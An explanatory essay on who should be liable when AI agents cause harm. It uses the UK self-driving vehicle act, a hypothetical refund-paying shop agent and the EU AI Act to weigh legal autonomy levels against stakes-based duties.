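*Levels of Autonomy: Liability in the age of AI Agents* (2024) uses the UK Act as a case study for deciding who should be liable when an agent causes harm, and proposes a preliminary taxonomy of autonomy to structure the debate.

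The Act's approach might apply to the shop as follows. A vendor gets its agent authorised to pay refunds of up to $100. If the agent pays a false $90 claim by itself, the vendor is responsible. If the agent passes a doubtful claim to an employee who has enough time and information to check it but approves it without looking, the shop is responsible. The shop is also responsible if it changes the agent to pay $500 refunds.

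This division is fair because each party answers for what it controls. But the UK immunity covers criminal offences such as speeding, and the shop mostly wants its money back. For road accidents, a separate UK rule makes the car's insurer pay the victim directly. Agents have no equivalent compulsory insurance, so a law that copied only the Act's categories would omit the rule that compensates victims.

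### For and against legal levels

The case for giving autonomy levels legal force is strongest where people need to know their duties in advance. Someone in a self-driving car has to know before opening their email whether the law expects them to watch the road. They couldn't work that out from a standard based on overall risk. Clear levels also let lawmakers match duties to roles, for example by requiring a manufacturer to prove that its car can monitor the road if the driver doesn't have to.

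A legal threshold for autonomy gives companies a reason to stay just below it. In December 2016, Uber tested self-driving cars in San Francisco without a permit, arguing that the cars needed a person to monitor them and so weren't autonomous under California law. The state revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber later applied for a permit.

With agents, this could be even easier. Say a law requires a $20,000 annual audit for any agent that pays money without human approval. The shop could instead have an employee click "approve" on all 400 refunds a day. At five seconds each, this takes 33 minutes a day and costs about $4,000 a year. The shop saves nearly $16,000, but its customers' money is no safer. Worse, the law would have pushed the shop towards partial autonomy with a person who can't check the refunds properly.

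An agent can also be at several levels at once. The shop's agent looks up orders freely but needs approval for large refunds. A regulator that graded the whole agent by its freest action would impose strict duties because of harmless lookups, and one that used its most common action would overlook the refunds. The UK Act avoids this problem by authorising each feature separately and requiring that people can tell which one is engaged at any moment. Nobody could follow an agent's changing permissions live, but its software could log which one applied to each action.

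Rules based on risk or function avoid some of these problems but have their own. The EU AI Act lets a provider conclude that a system in a listed area isn't high-risk if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. Companies can therefore game the task description instead of the autonomy level. Risk categories also don't establish who should have acted when something went wrong.

For agents, it seems better to impose legal duties based on the stakes of an action and assign them based on a person's role. For payments above a certain size, a law could require either an effective human check or an equivalent automatic safeguard. A company that relied on the human check would have to test it with planted errors to show that it works. The agent's overall autonomy level would then be a useful description, but no legal duty would depend on it.

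### What experience would decide it

If the UK scheme starts in 2027, cars will provide the first real comparison. Researchers could count, under the UK scheme and under California's rules, how often courts struggle to identify who was responsible and how many makers sell cars that do nearly all the driving but stay just outside the legal definition. To compare crashes, they would also need the miles driven with each system on, which Consumer Reports wants regulators to collect.

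A government could try voluntary certificates for agents in one industry. Two bodies would grade the same agents independently, and insurers would record losses for agents that do similar work with similar payment limits. Legal levels would deserve serious consideration if the two bodies nearly always agreed and agents at higher levels still caused larger losses after accounting for the stakes. Lawmakers should leave levels out of the law if the grades often differed, or if companies tried to get lower grades by adding approvers who refused almost nothing.
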